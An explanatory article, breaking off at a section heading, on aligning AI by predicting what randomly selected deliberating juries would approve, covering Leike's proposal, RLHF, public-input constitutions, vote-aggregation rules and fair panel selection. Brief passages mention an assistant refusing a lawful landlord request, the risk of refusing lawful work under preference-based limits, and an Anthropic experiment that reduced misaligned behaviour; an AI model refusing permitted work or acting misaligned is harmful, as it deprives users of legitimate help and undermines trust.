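# Training AI to predict what a randomly sampled human jury would approve

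## The proposal and its parts

Training an AI on predicted jury verdicts is a proposed way of deciding how an AI system should behave where reasonable people disagree. The developer randomly selects ordinary people, gives them balanced information about something the system did or might do, lets them discuss it, and asks whether they approve. Because such panels are slow and expensive, the developer also trains a second model to predict what a panel would have answered, and uses its predictions to train the AI on the many cases no panel reviews. The idea combines the citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen members of the public work through a policy question, with the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings.

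Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), set out a detailed version of the idea in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023). Paul Christiano's oversight by random consultation and Vitalik Buterin's "distilled human judgement" also have people judge a few cases and a model stand in for them on the rest.

Suppose a landlord tells the AI assistant that handles their email to send a tenant an eviction notice just before a holiday. The notice is lawful but harsh. The assistant could send it without comment, send it and remark on the timing, ask first whether it can wait a few days, or refuse. The law does not settle which of these the assistant should do. More facts might not settle it either, since two people who agree on everything that will happen to the tenant can still disagree about whether an assistant should speak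 up.

### Who settles such questions now

The company that develops an AI model mostly decides how it should behave. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. Any employee can comment on it or propose changes, dozens have written parts of it, and staff from across the company approve the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company also collects public feedback and has made many changes because of it. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI still writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them, as Newsroom America reported in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Developers who build products on the models direct them within those boundaries,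 and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and those developers.

The guidance that OpenAI described in March 2026 contains two conflicting hints for the landlord's assistant. In one worked example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model opens by asking the user to justify the business ethically. By analogy, the assistant should send the notice without giving its opinion. But the guidance on side effects favours reversible steps and fewer bad surprises, which is a reason to check with the landlord before sending something hard to take back. Somebody has to weigh the two, and OpenAI grants that models often work where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree".

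Leike objected in 2023 that technology companies made these choices largely on their own. OpenAI employees wrote the content policies and often disagreed about the details, as people do on questions of value. Leike worried that without a process for involving the public, commercial incentives would determine the answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a 2025 blog post, lists other possible final authorities once AI systems matter to the economy and the military: the company's leadership, the government, the written spec, or the model's own understanding of morality. The post treats Leike's proposal as a way to give the average person that authority. In theory the proposal is fair, and it gives no organisation unlimited power.

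### Learning from human ratings

The jury proposal is easiest to understand as a change to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for shaping a chatbot's behaviour. In its usual form, people see a prompt with two possible responses and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward $r$. Training adjusts these numbers until they fit the recorded choices under a rule such as

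$$P(\text{a rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards then correspond to an even split among raters, and a lead of one point means that about 73% pick A.

After that, the raters are no longer needed. The chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the chatbot to produce responses that score well, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the raters' recorded choices.

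*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the reasoning behind the approach. Nobody can write down precise rules for human values, but people can often judge particular cases, so developers ask them many questions, train a model on the answers, and optimise the AI against that model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this method, so it already contains a predictor of human approval. The jury proposal changes whose approval the model predicts and the conditions under which people give it.

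Both changes address known weaknesses. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) point out that the people who rate responses are typically a convenience sample, meaning whoever was easy to recruit. From a public dataset of 57,750 comparisons by 1,394 raters, they drew a panel of 145 raters by lottery, with quotas that roughly matched US adults on seven attributes, including age, education and religion. They then trained one small language model on the panel's 5,737 comparisons and another on those of all the raters. A separate AI model ranked the models' responses against 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. The panel-trained model beat the other 61.8% of the time, with a tenth of the data. This is decent evidence that the make-up of the rater pool matters, although the judge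 was an AI model and only 56 of the 145 panel members came from the dataset's US group.

Better recruitment doesn't make people answer more carefully or know more. Irving and Askell expect direct questions to draw mostly fast, intuitive answers, and some questions need knowledge that the person lacks, such as their example of whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice. Someone comparing two ways of handling the landlord's request may not know how long a tenant has to respond to a notice, or whether a week's delay would harm the landlord. In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike argued more broadly that human feedback, then the main way developers aligned ChatGPT, would not scale because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing.

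### Juries, verdicts and predictors

Sortition means choosing people for a public task by lottery. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos et al., 2025) uses the word for the random selection of an assembly's members. Organisers usually add quotas so that the group resembles the population. A mini-public is a group chosen this way that learns about a question and discusses it before giving its view.

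The jury, or panel, in this proposal is a mini-public with the narrow job of judging whether a given piece of AI behaviour is acceptable. Like a criminal jury, it is chosen by lottery, but it need not be unanimous and may have far more than twelve members. Its verdict is the result of combining the members' votes or ratings by a fixed rule, such as a simple majority.

Deliberative polls closely resemble the jury proposal. Researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information and time for discussion, and survey them again to measure how their opinions changed. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx use such changes as a standard for judging AI's influence on people's beliefs. In their experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six leading language models, and four earlier deliberative polls were used for comparison. Both this standard and the jury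 proposal rest on the assumption that opinions formed after information and discussion should guide us more than opinions formed without them.

The proposal also uses two AI models, a predictor and an agent. The predictor forecasts a jury's verdict on a case that no jury has seen. The developer uses these forecasts to help train or choose the behaviour of the agent, which in this example is the landlord's assistant. Both models may start as copies of the same language model.

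Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project from the late 2010s, was a precursor to the jury predictor. Its researchers wanted a model that could forecast conclusions people reach only after long thought, such as whether a politician's statement is true. One such judgment might take five hours, which makes each training example very expensive. They therefore collected a few slow judgments and many quick ones, and used the quick ones as noisy evidence about the slow ones. A jury predictor could be trained the same way, as long as its target remains the slow judgment.

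### Three things "approval" can mean

That is easy to forget, because "do what people approve of" covers at least three targets.

An AI could aim at each individual's immediate answer, $q_i$, which is 1 if person $i$ approves and 0 if they disapprove. A system that predicts $q_i$ can suit each user, so it sends the eviction notice without comment for a landlord who prefers that and raises the timing with one who would want to hear about it. Leike treats this as a separate problem, aligning AI to individual preferences, and expects everyone to want it solved. Predicting individual answers does not help with defaults that must hold for all users, and in the eviction case it leaves out the tenant, who is not a user.

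The majority's immediate judgment is a single answer for everybody, found by comparing the average of $q_i$ over the whole population with one half. An ordinary opinion poll estimates this average. Sortition alone changes who answers but not how quickly they answer, so training on a representative set of raters comes closer to the majority's immediate judgment than to a jury's view. The panel that Sana and colleagues drew never met or discussed anything.

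What a jury says after information and discussion is a different quantity. Write $d_i(S)$ for the answer person $i$ gives after serving on panel $S$. The $S$ has to be there, because what people conclude depends partly on who else was in the room. Under majority rule the panel approves if

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} d_i(S) > \frac{1}{2}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of members.

Suppose that 60 out of 100 people, asked before any discussion, would let the assistant send the notice without comment because it is lawful and the landlord ordered it. A panel of 100 then hears from landlords who have gone months without rent and from tenants who have received such a letter just before a holiday. Someone points out that asking the landlord a one-line question would take almost no effort. Now perhaps 40 approve. Opinion could also shift the other way, if the members decide that they don't want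 software commenting on their correspondence. These numbers are invented, but a gap of that kind would make a predictor trained on quick answers wrong about the jury, however well it had learned to predict those answers.

Views differ on how much deliberation the target should include. Irving and Askell describe an ideal that philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the answer a person would give if they had unlimited time, all the world's knowledge and every bias pointed out to them. A jury with a briefing pack and a weekend to deliberate partly approximates this ideal. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) target people's final, deliberate judgments about which futures they prefer. They add that some rule must combine many people's judgments into a decision, but take no position on which rule is right.

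The agent can still act when people disagree after deliberating. Irving and Askell suggest that a system which recognises a contested question can pick an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or wait for people to deliberate further. Asking the landlord "before the holiday or after?" might be such an action, though it would not satisfy someone who thinks the assistant should simply do as it is told.

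### Leike's simulated deliberative democracy

Leike's four-step proposal concerns questions that reasonable people would disagree on even with the same information, because they care about different things. The examples from 2023 were whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke and how it should respond to someone who asks about abortion. Leike expected harder questions to follow, such as which scientific research to pursue.

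The first part of the proposal is to collect value questions. Hired workers go through chatbot conversations and mark those that touch on sensitive subjects, fall into grey areas of the content policy, or show a default behaviour that people might dispute. They leave out mathematics, plain factual questions and other tasks where the difficulty is purely intellectual.

Next, people from varied backgrounds deliberate on those questions while the developer records everything. Leike wants AI to do as much of the intellectual work as possible so that the participants can concentrate on values. An AI system researches the issue and writes a neutral, Wikipedia-style briefing, an assistant answers participants' factual questions, and another system may act as facilitator. Participants then talk to each other, look for compromises and explain how they decided. Each also writes a page or two about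 what shaped their views, including their upbringing, politics, firm moral convictions and formative events. Leike prefers these accounts to demographic labels because people who share a label often hold very different views.

In the third step, the developer fine-tunes a language model on the recordings to imitate how each participant deliberated, given that person's background. Leike considers three ways of measuring success. The first is the standard training loss, but it mostly tracks word choice, which hardly matters here. The second is to have participants rate how well the model represents them. The third is to compare the simulated outcome with the decision of a real mini-public, which comes closest to measuring what matters but costs the most.

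In the last step, simulation, copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate on a new question, and an aggregation rule turns the result into one answer. The copies might argue until they reach a compromise, or hold a vote. The developer should also rerun the debate with a different set of copies to see whether the answer changes, and keep checking some outcomes against real people.

Leike imagines a button beside each ChatGPT response that lets the user contest it. Pressing the button convenes a simulated mini-public to deliberate on whether the response was appropriate. The user can read the whole deliberation on another page and join in. If the mini-public disagrees with ChatGPT, the user can either send the case to human reviewers, who may use it in training, or keep everything private and discard the result. The landlord could press the button after an unwanted remark about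 holidays, but the tenant could not, because the tenant never sees the assistant.

Convening real people for each question would be expensive and slow. Leike puts the cost of a reasonably representative mini-public at hundreds of thousands of dollars. At 200,000 dollars per panel, a million questions would cost 200 billion dollars if each panel answered one question, or 2 billion if each answered a hundred. Real panels also take weeks or months, while a chatbot needs a preliminary answer in minutes. Leike estimated that the OpenAI model gpt-3.5-turbo, at its March 2023 price, was about 200 times cheaper than the fastest typist on the US minimum wage, so one dollar could buy a deliberation that would take people tens of hours. That estimate compares only the price of producing the words. Astral Codex Ten makes the same case, noting that an AI might consult a jury several times in a single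 chat.

Leike argues that important decisions should always involve people, through real mini-publics or other democratic institutions, and that the simulation is a cheap approximation for the rest. For instance, a democratic process could write an AI's constitution, but it could not judge every training example to which the developer applies that constitution.

The post is frank about drawbacks:

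- Most people never take part. Part of a real mini-public's appeal is that anyone might be called, and the simulation lacks this. Those who supply the recordings in the second step have far more influence than everyone else.
- A great deal depends on the aggregation rule. A simple vote tends to neglect strongly held minority views, and any rule may reproduce the existing distribution of power.
- Nobody is clearly accountable for a bad verdict. People can read the transcript, correct the data and adjust the settings, but no person made the decision.
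- A democratic process can produce a silly result. Leike's example is Boaty McBoatface, the winning name in a British online poll for naming a research ship.
- Language models carry harmful stereotypes from their training data, and a simulated participant may be a caricature.
- Simulating how someone changes their mind was technically hard in 2023, and Leike expected performance to suffer on very niche views and on questions unlike those in the recordings.

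Elsewhere in the post, Leike calls legitimacy a major weakness because the process relies on complicated technology that most people do not understand. He also sees a warning sign in using technology to fix a social problem that technology created.

Some of the advantages are hard to combine. Leike likes that a simulated panel can include backgrounds that no available person has, but also says that the simulation can be checked against reality only when the backgrounds belong to real people who could deliberate. The developer could make simulated participants unusually willing to compromise, but they would then be less like the people they represent. And since the best test of the simulation is a real mini-public, the savings depend on how few real ones the developer can hold and still test it adequately.

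Astral Codex Ten raises a more political worry, that the company may ignore a verdict it dislikes or handpick the next jury. Leike's design does not prevent this, and its scores for fairness and the builders' incentives carry the caveat that much depends on who builds the system and how.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues had earlier trained a model to write statements that people who disagree would approve of, in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Leike calls this a first step. The distant goal is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. For now, Leike wants the scheme to reflect only today's values, so it can include moral progress only after people change their minds and someone records new deliberations.

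A simulated conversation is optional. A predictor can predict the verdict directly from a description of the case, or predict each juror's vote and then combine the votes, as in jury learning. The agent can consult the predictor each time it acts, or the developer can use the predictions as the reward during training, as RLHF does with the reward model's score.

### The pipeline

1. The developer sets the question and fixes the rule for combining votes. For the landlord's assistant the question might be: "Is it acceptable to send this notice without comment?"
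2. A lottery with quotas draws a panel from the population whose approval is supposed to count, tenants and landlords included.
3. The panel members read a balanced briefing, put questions to experts and discuss the case.
4. The members vote, and the rule turns their votes into a verdict. If 40 of 100 approve and the rule is a simple majority, the verdict is that sending the notice without comment is not acceptable.
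5. The developer repeats this for as many cases as the budget allows and trains the predictor on the verdicts.
6. The developer audits the predictor by sending randomly chosen new cases to real juries and comparing their verdicts with its forecasts.
7. The developer trains the agent on the predictor's output. The agent tries different ways of handling the landlord's request, the predictor estimates how a jury would judge each one, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

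## What the jury is asked and how its votes are combined

Before sampling the jurors, the developer has to decide what the jury will judge and how to combine its votes into one verdict. Changing either choice can reverse the verdict, even if every juror's opinion stays the same.

### Actions, comparisons and rules

A jury could judge a single action, compare two actions, or approve a written rule that someone else applies later. In the landlord's case, it might decide whether the assistant may send the eviction notice without comment, whether doing so is better than asking first, or whether assistants in general should check before sending anything that seriously affects a third party.

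Judging each action on its own gives an absolute answer, so the jury can find all of the assistant's options acceptable, or none of them. But each juror must decide how good an action has to be to count as "acceptable", and two jurors who feel the same way about the notice may set different thresholds.

Comparisons avoid that problem and can be used directly in RLHF, but they don't provide a threshold for approval. The reward model's formula uses only the difference $r_A - r_B$, so adding ten points to every reward leaves its predictions unchanged. A predictor trained only on comparisons can rank asking first above sending the notice, but it can't tell whether both are acceptable or both are unacceptable.

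Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a third of the jurors rank sending the notice first, asking first second, and refusing last. Another third prefer asking, then refusing, then sending. The rest dislike being questioned by software and think it should either refuse or obey, so they rank refusing first, sending second and asking last. Two thirds of the jury then prefer sending to asking, two thirds prefer asking to refusing, and two thirds prefer refusing to sending. If each action gets a single score, no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities.

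A rule covers many cases at once, and people can read it and argue for changing it. OpenAI defends explicit rules partly because, if the only instruction were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide what to refuse and people would have no way to debate it. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which still needs something like case law for situations its drafters did not foresee. Rules from a jury have the same weakness. Twelve jurors might all approve of "avoid bad surprises" but split evenly over the eviction notice, which would leave the decision to whoever applies the rule.

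### Two attempts to get rules from the public

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked the public for rules directly. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, collaborated on the project. They recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and geography, and screened out anyone who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderation removed duplicate, nonsensical and irrelevant statements, leaving 275.

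The researchers wanted principles that different camps could accept, so they did not simply take the most popular ones. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and each statement $s$ received a score called group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

This score multiplies the estimated chances that a random member of each group $g$ agrees. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72. One with 100% and 40% scores 0.40, although its average support is 70% if the groups are equally large. The researchers took statements in descending order of score until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. This put the cut-off at 0.723.

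They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The method was constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses against a constitution of written principles and training favours the responses it rates higher. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

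The publicly trained model showed less bias than the other model on all nine social dimensions of a test for stereotyped answers, and their language and mathematics scores were within half a percentage point of each other. It also behaved differently in ways that match its constitution. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. It also seems to have declined more often to give an opinion on political survey questions.

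So principles from the public can change a model without making it less capable. It is harder to say whether the model did what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of how well it followed its constitution. They also adopted each principle independently and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. The eviction notice involves such a conflict, because being helpful means sending it while being considerate means hesitating. The shares of people agreeing and disagreeing with the typical statement were 75 percentage points apart, but some of this apparent broad consensus about AI behaviour probably exists because general statements leave out such conflicts.

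The choice of which statements people may vote on also goes out of date. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything, but an assistant with access to a landlord's email can report it.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI gave its Model Spec to a reasoning model and had it rank the same responses. Participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of responses, random rankings would score 50%. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

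OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model proposed new wording and kept the changes that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted proposals, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported each one. The researcher caught things that the automated method missed, such as that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, the second method wouldn't scale to a million participants, because a researcher can't read that many answers.

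Neither method solves the problem of inferring rules from cases, because many rules fit the same rankings. OpenAI acknowledges that the only way to be sure would be to go back and ask people about the proposed rule and its effects, which it did not do. Participants also judged each behaviour in isolation, so someone could rank an erotic story highly without having thought about children's safety.

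A jury predictor needs verdicts on cases. Each case should ask about a single action, because a comparison shows which action the jury prefers but not whether it would approve either one. Written rules are useful for telling the public what to expect, and the developer can test a rule by having a jury judge several cases that the rule would decide. If the jury approves the rule but rejects its results in those cases, the rule needs rewriting.

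### How far the public shapes the rules now

The largest laboratories consult the public but make the final decisions themselves. After the 2025 exercise, OpenAI weighed the proposed changes against its safety policy and product plans, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The higher a rule stood in the Spec's hierarchy, the less willing OpenAI was to change it. When it published the reorganised Spec in October 2026, it asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

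Some of the new text is relevant to the landlord's assistant. Newsroom America reports that acting with care, one of the five values, includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected, which would cover the tenant. But OpenAI moved the section on controlling side effects from the "root" level, which users can't override, to defaults that users can explicitly switch off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets that change, though the post includes an AI model's assessment that it made no practical difference. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new worked examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. A collection of jury verdicts on such cases could help.

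Another new passage says the model may point out that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its forecast of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI wrote this about individual users, developers and itself. A developer who let a predicted jury verdict override the landlord would face a similar objection, because no jury has decided anything about that notice.

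Anthropic also consults widely, but it does not choose people by lottery. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues thank external reviewers in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) and list several Claude models among its authors. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026), Anthropic described talks with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it hoped might inform the constitution. One session led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. The participants were invited, and many had to sign nondisclosure agreements, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). Anthropic has also reached far more people. Its *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on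 interviews in which an AI asked users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears, but did not have them vote on rules.

None of these consultations gives a sample of the public a vote that binds the company. *Collective Constitutional AI* came closest, because the votes determined most of a constitution. However, the researchers used that constitution to train an experimental model.

### How the wording changes the target

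What a predictor learns about a juror depends on which question she is asked. For example, a juror who would never send an eviction notice just before a holiday might answer no to "Do you approve of the assistant sending it without comment?" She might answer yes to "Is this acceptable, even if you would do otherwise?" because she thinks the decision belongs to the landlord. She might answer no to "Would most people accept this?" because she assumes that most people share her distaste.

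The first wording collects personal preferences. If the developer used the answers to set limits, the assistant would refuse lawful requests only because most jurors would have made a different choice. The second wording measures tolerance, so it permits more. That suits an assistant serving people who disagree, and it best fits the jury's task.

The third wording is a factual question about other people, which jurors can get wrong. Eight of twelve might find the notice acceptable while all twelve believe that most people would object. The jury would then unanimously answer "no", even though the correct answer, at least for that jury, is "yes". Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The wording can be useful as a second question because it encourages jurors to think about people who aren't present, but a predictor trained on it forecasts what people believe about each other's opinions.

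The question also has to make clear whose conduct the jurors are judging, because a juror can think the landlord is heartless and still think the assistant was right to send the email. The question should mention the assistant's alternatives, because silence looks worse once people realise that the assistant could have asked a one-line question.

Small changes to the wording after the vote also matter. Participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* voted on statements such as "AI should be respectful". Huang and colleagues changed this to "Choose the response that is most respectful" to fit the training method. Someone who wants an assistant to be respectful has asked for a minimum level of respect, and may not want the most respectful response when another is clearer.

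### Twelve ratings and five kinds of rule

Suppose twelve jurors rate how acceptable it is to send the notice without comment, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). A rating of 6 or more counts as approval.

| Jurors | Ratings | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords | 8, 7 | 2 of 2 |
| Homeowners | 7, 6, 6, 6, 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Tenants | 6, 6, 1, 1, 1 | 2 of 5 |

Eight of the twelve approve, most of them mildly. Three of the four objectors feel as strongly as the scale allows. The verdict depends on the rule:

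| Rule | Requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | At least 7 approve | 8 | Acceptable |
| Two-thirds majority | At least 8 approve | 8 | Acceptable |
| Three-quarters majority | At least 9 approve | 8 | Not acceptable |
| Unanimity | All 12 approve | 8 | Not acceptable |
| Mean rating | Above 5.5 | 4.8 | Not acceptable |
| Worst-off group | Lowest group mean above 5.5 | 3.0 (tenants) | Not acceptable |

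A strong formal argument supports simple majority. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, favours neither option, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. But it does not account for how much people care, so it would give the same verdict if the four objectors had each rated the notice a 5.

A supermajority rule favours whatever option applies when the vote falls short. That is reasonable for an action that is hard to undo, but the developer must say what the fallback is. There might not be nine votes either for sending the notice silently or for holding up a lawful notice, and the assistant still has to do something. Unanimity is the extreme case, since it gives every juror a veto. Even if each of twelve jurors independently had a 95% chance of approving, all of them would approve only 54% of the time, so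 the prediction would mostly be a guess about whether the panel contained a dissenter.

The mean reflects how strongly jurors feel, so four objectors outweigh eight approvers here. Averaging requires one person's 1 to mean the same as another's. Had the three angriest tenants written 4 instead of 1, the mean would have been 5.6 and the notice would have passed. Jurors who understand that extreme scores move the mean more have a reason to exaggerate.

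Protecting the worst-off group makes sense when the harm falls mainly on one side, as it does on tenants here, but choosing the groups is difficult. If the developer combined tenants and homeowners as "people who are not landlords", the lowest group mean would rise from 3.0 to 4.3. With other numbers, such a merger could change the verdict. Group-aware consensus also lowers the score when any group's approval is low, because it multiplies the groups' approval rates, but it finds its groups in the voting patterns. Applied to the three housing groups, it gives 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, far below the 0.723 cut-off. That cut-off only makes sense for two groups, because five groups that each approve by 90% would score 0.59 and fail.

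No rule in the table is clearly correct, and systems that search for the response with the highest predicted agreement in a group also have to choose one. The developer should at least fix the rule before seeing any ratings, since someone who had already seen these twelve ratings could get either verdict by choosing the rule afterwards. Recording every rating and training the predictor on the individual ratings also helps, because outsiders can then recompute the verdict under other rules and see which cases depend on the choice.

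### When the reasons contradict the verdict

A deeper problem with majority voting appears when jurors give reasons. Suppose three jurors agree that sending silently is unacceptable if two claims are true: the timing will seriously harm the tenant, and an assistant should speak up before helping to cause serious harm. If either claim is false, they think silence is acceptable.

| | The timing does serious harm | Assistants should speak up about serious harm | Silent sending is unacceptable |
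|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Juror 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Juror 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each juror's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars had noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied it as a general problem of group judgment and call it the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that no method of combining votes, whether majority rule or another, can accept every consistent combination of individual views, count all jurors equally, decide every proposition by the same test, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

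A bigger panel doesn't prevent this contradiction either. If 60% of people accept each premise and the two opinions are unrelated, only 36% accept both. A panel of a thousand would almost certainly accept each premise by majority vote but reject the two together.

Suppose another notice will arrive on the day of the tenant's surgery, and all three jurors agree that the harm is serious. Juror 3 now joins Juror 1 in objecting, which reverses the verdict. A predictor that had inferred from the first verdict that this jury tolerates silence would be wrong about the second case. A predictor that relied on the majority's stated reasons would be right about the second case but wrong about the first. With enough examples, a predictor might learn to forecast both verdicts, but the standard it learned would still contradict the reasons that most jurors accept. Anyone who tried to write that standard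 down as a rule, as OpenAI tried to infer rules from rankings, would encounter the contradiction.

One option is to have the jury vote only on the premises and then derive the conclusion from them. In the example, this makes silent sending unacceptable. The jury's position is then consistent, and the developer can explain it, but two of the three jurors disagree with the result. If a conclusion depends on three premises and each juror rejects a different one, every premise passes by two votes to one, and the jury adopts a conclusion that all its members reject. Somebody also has to choose the premises, and jurors who care about the outcome may vote on them dishonestly.

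The opposite reply is to have jurors vote only on the conclusion and to attribute no reasons to the jury as a whole. This fits the pipeline's definition of a verdict, and most jurors will agree with each result. But it means no longer expecting the verdicts to form a principle.

A third possibility is to require more than two thirds of jurors to agree before the jury gives an answer. If more than two thirds accept the first premise, more than two thirds accept the second, and more than two thirds reject the conclusion, then at least one juror must hold all three positions, which no consistent juror does. The rule therefore prevents the contradiction, but the jury will often have no answer. In the table, every column splits exactly two to one, so the jury would have no answer on any of the three propositions.

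The developer could also show the jurors their own table and ask them to discuss it. Juror 3 might be persuaded about the harm, or Juror 1 might decide that speaking up is not the assistant's place. If they still disagree, the developer can train the predictor on each juror's answers to the premises as well as the conclusion. Each juror's standards can be consistent even when the majority's are not, so the contradiction then appears when the votes are combined, and people can see it and decide which of these replies to adopt.

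## Drawing a panel that represents the population

Most people who receive a jury letter decline, so the developer can't fill the panel just by drawing names at random. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) gives typical acceptance rates of 2 to 5%. Organisers therefore write to thousands of randomly chosen residents, form a pool from those who volunteer, and hold a second lottery within the pool.

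Before German organisers send out letters, they must decide which municipalities to contact. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) proposes algorithms for keeping the number of municipalities low while dividing the letters sensibly among them. For example, a larger town on the list should never get fewer letters than a smaller one.

### Why the second lottery needs quotas

Some groups, commonly including university graduates, volunteer more readily than others. Suppose graduates make up 35% of adults and accept 5% of the time, while everyone else accepts 2% of the time. Ten thousand letters would bring in 175 graduates and 130 others, so graduates would make up 57% of the pool. To match the population, a panel of 40 needs 14 graduates and 26 others. A graduate in the pool therefore has an 8% chance of a seat (14 out of 175), and a non-graduate has a 20% chance (26 out of 130). These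 unequal chances in the second lottery offset the unequal acceptance rates, so among people who are sent a letter, both groups have the same average chance of a seat, 0.4%.

Real quotas are usually ranges, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and organisers impose them on several attributes at once. Finding any panel that meets them all is computationally hard. Older algorithms added people one at a time and avoided choices that looked likely to break a quota later. This usually produced a valid panel, but some volunteers had almost no chance of joining it. Flanigan and colleagues examined ten real selections using the method the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser, relied on at the time. In eight of them, at least one volunteer had less than a 1 in 300 chance of being selected, although the average chance was between 6% and 27%. The volunteers with very low chances tended to have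 many features that were overrepresented in the pool.

### How LEXIMIN works

LEXIMIN, the replacement that Flanigan and colleagues designed, chooses a lottery over whole panels. If $\lambda(P)$ is the probability of drawing panel $P$, then volunteer $i$ has a selection probability of

$$\pi_i = \sum_{P \ni i} \lambda(P)$$

Among lotteries over panels that meet the quotas, LEXIMIN selects the one whose lowest $\pi_i$ is highest. If several lotteries tie, it selects the one whose second-lowest $\pi_i$ is highest, and so on.

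Suppose a panel of two needs one tenant and one homeowner, and also one person under 40 and one who is 40 or over. Seven people volunteer:

| Volunteers | Housing | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Amir | Tenant | Under 40 |
| Bea, Ben, Bo | Homeowner | 40 or over |
| Dev | Tenant | 40 or over |
| Eve | Homeowner | Under 40 |

1. Find the valid panels. Ana or Amir can sit with Bea, Ben or Bo, which makes six panels. Dev can sit only with Eve, which makes a seventh.
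2. Raise the lowest chance. If the Dev–Eve panel has probability $p$, Dev and Eve each have a chance of $p$, while Bea, Ben and Bo get at best $(1-p)/3$ each. The lowest chance is highest when these are equal, at $p = 1/4$.
3. Raise the next lowest. Those five people now have 1/4 each, and Ana and Amir share the remaining 3/4. Giving Ana 1/2 and Amir 1/4 would leave the lowest chance unchanged, but LEXIMIN prefers 3/8 each because that lifts Amir.
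4. Draw one panel from this lottery.

The chances cannot be exactly equal here, because everyone would need a 2/7 (29%) chance, and giving Dev and Eve 2/7 leaves Bea, Ben and Bo with only 24% each.

A real pool allows too many panels to list. The algorithm starts with a few panels, computes the fairest lottery over them, searches for the missing panel that would improve fairness most, adds it, and repeats until no addition helps. This took 6 seconds for a pool of 161 people and 67 minutes for one of 1,727. In the ten real selections, the lowest chance any volunteer had of being selected rose to between 26% and 65% of the average. The public can also watch the draw. For a Michigan assembly, organisers turned the lottery into 1,000 numbered panels and used lottery machines to draw the three digits of the winning panel's number. Each volunteer could look up how many of the 1,000 panels included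 them.

### Who sits with whom

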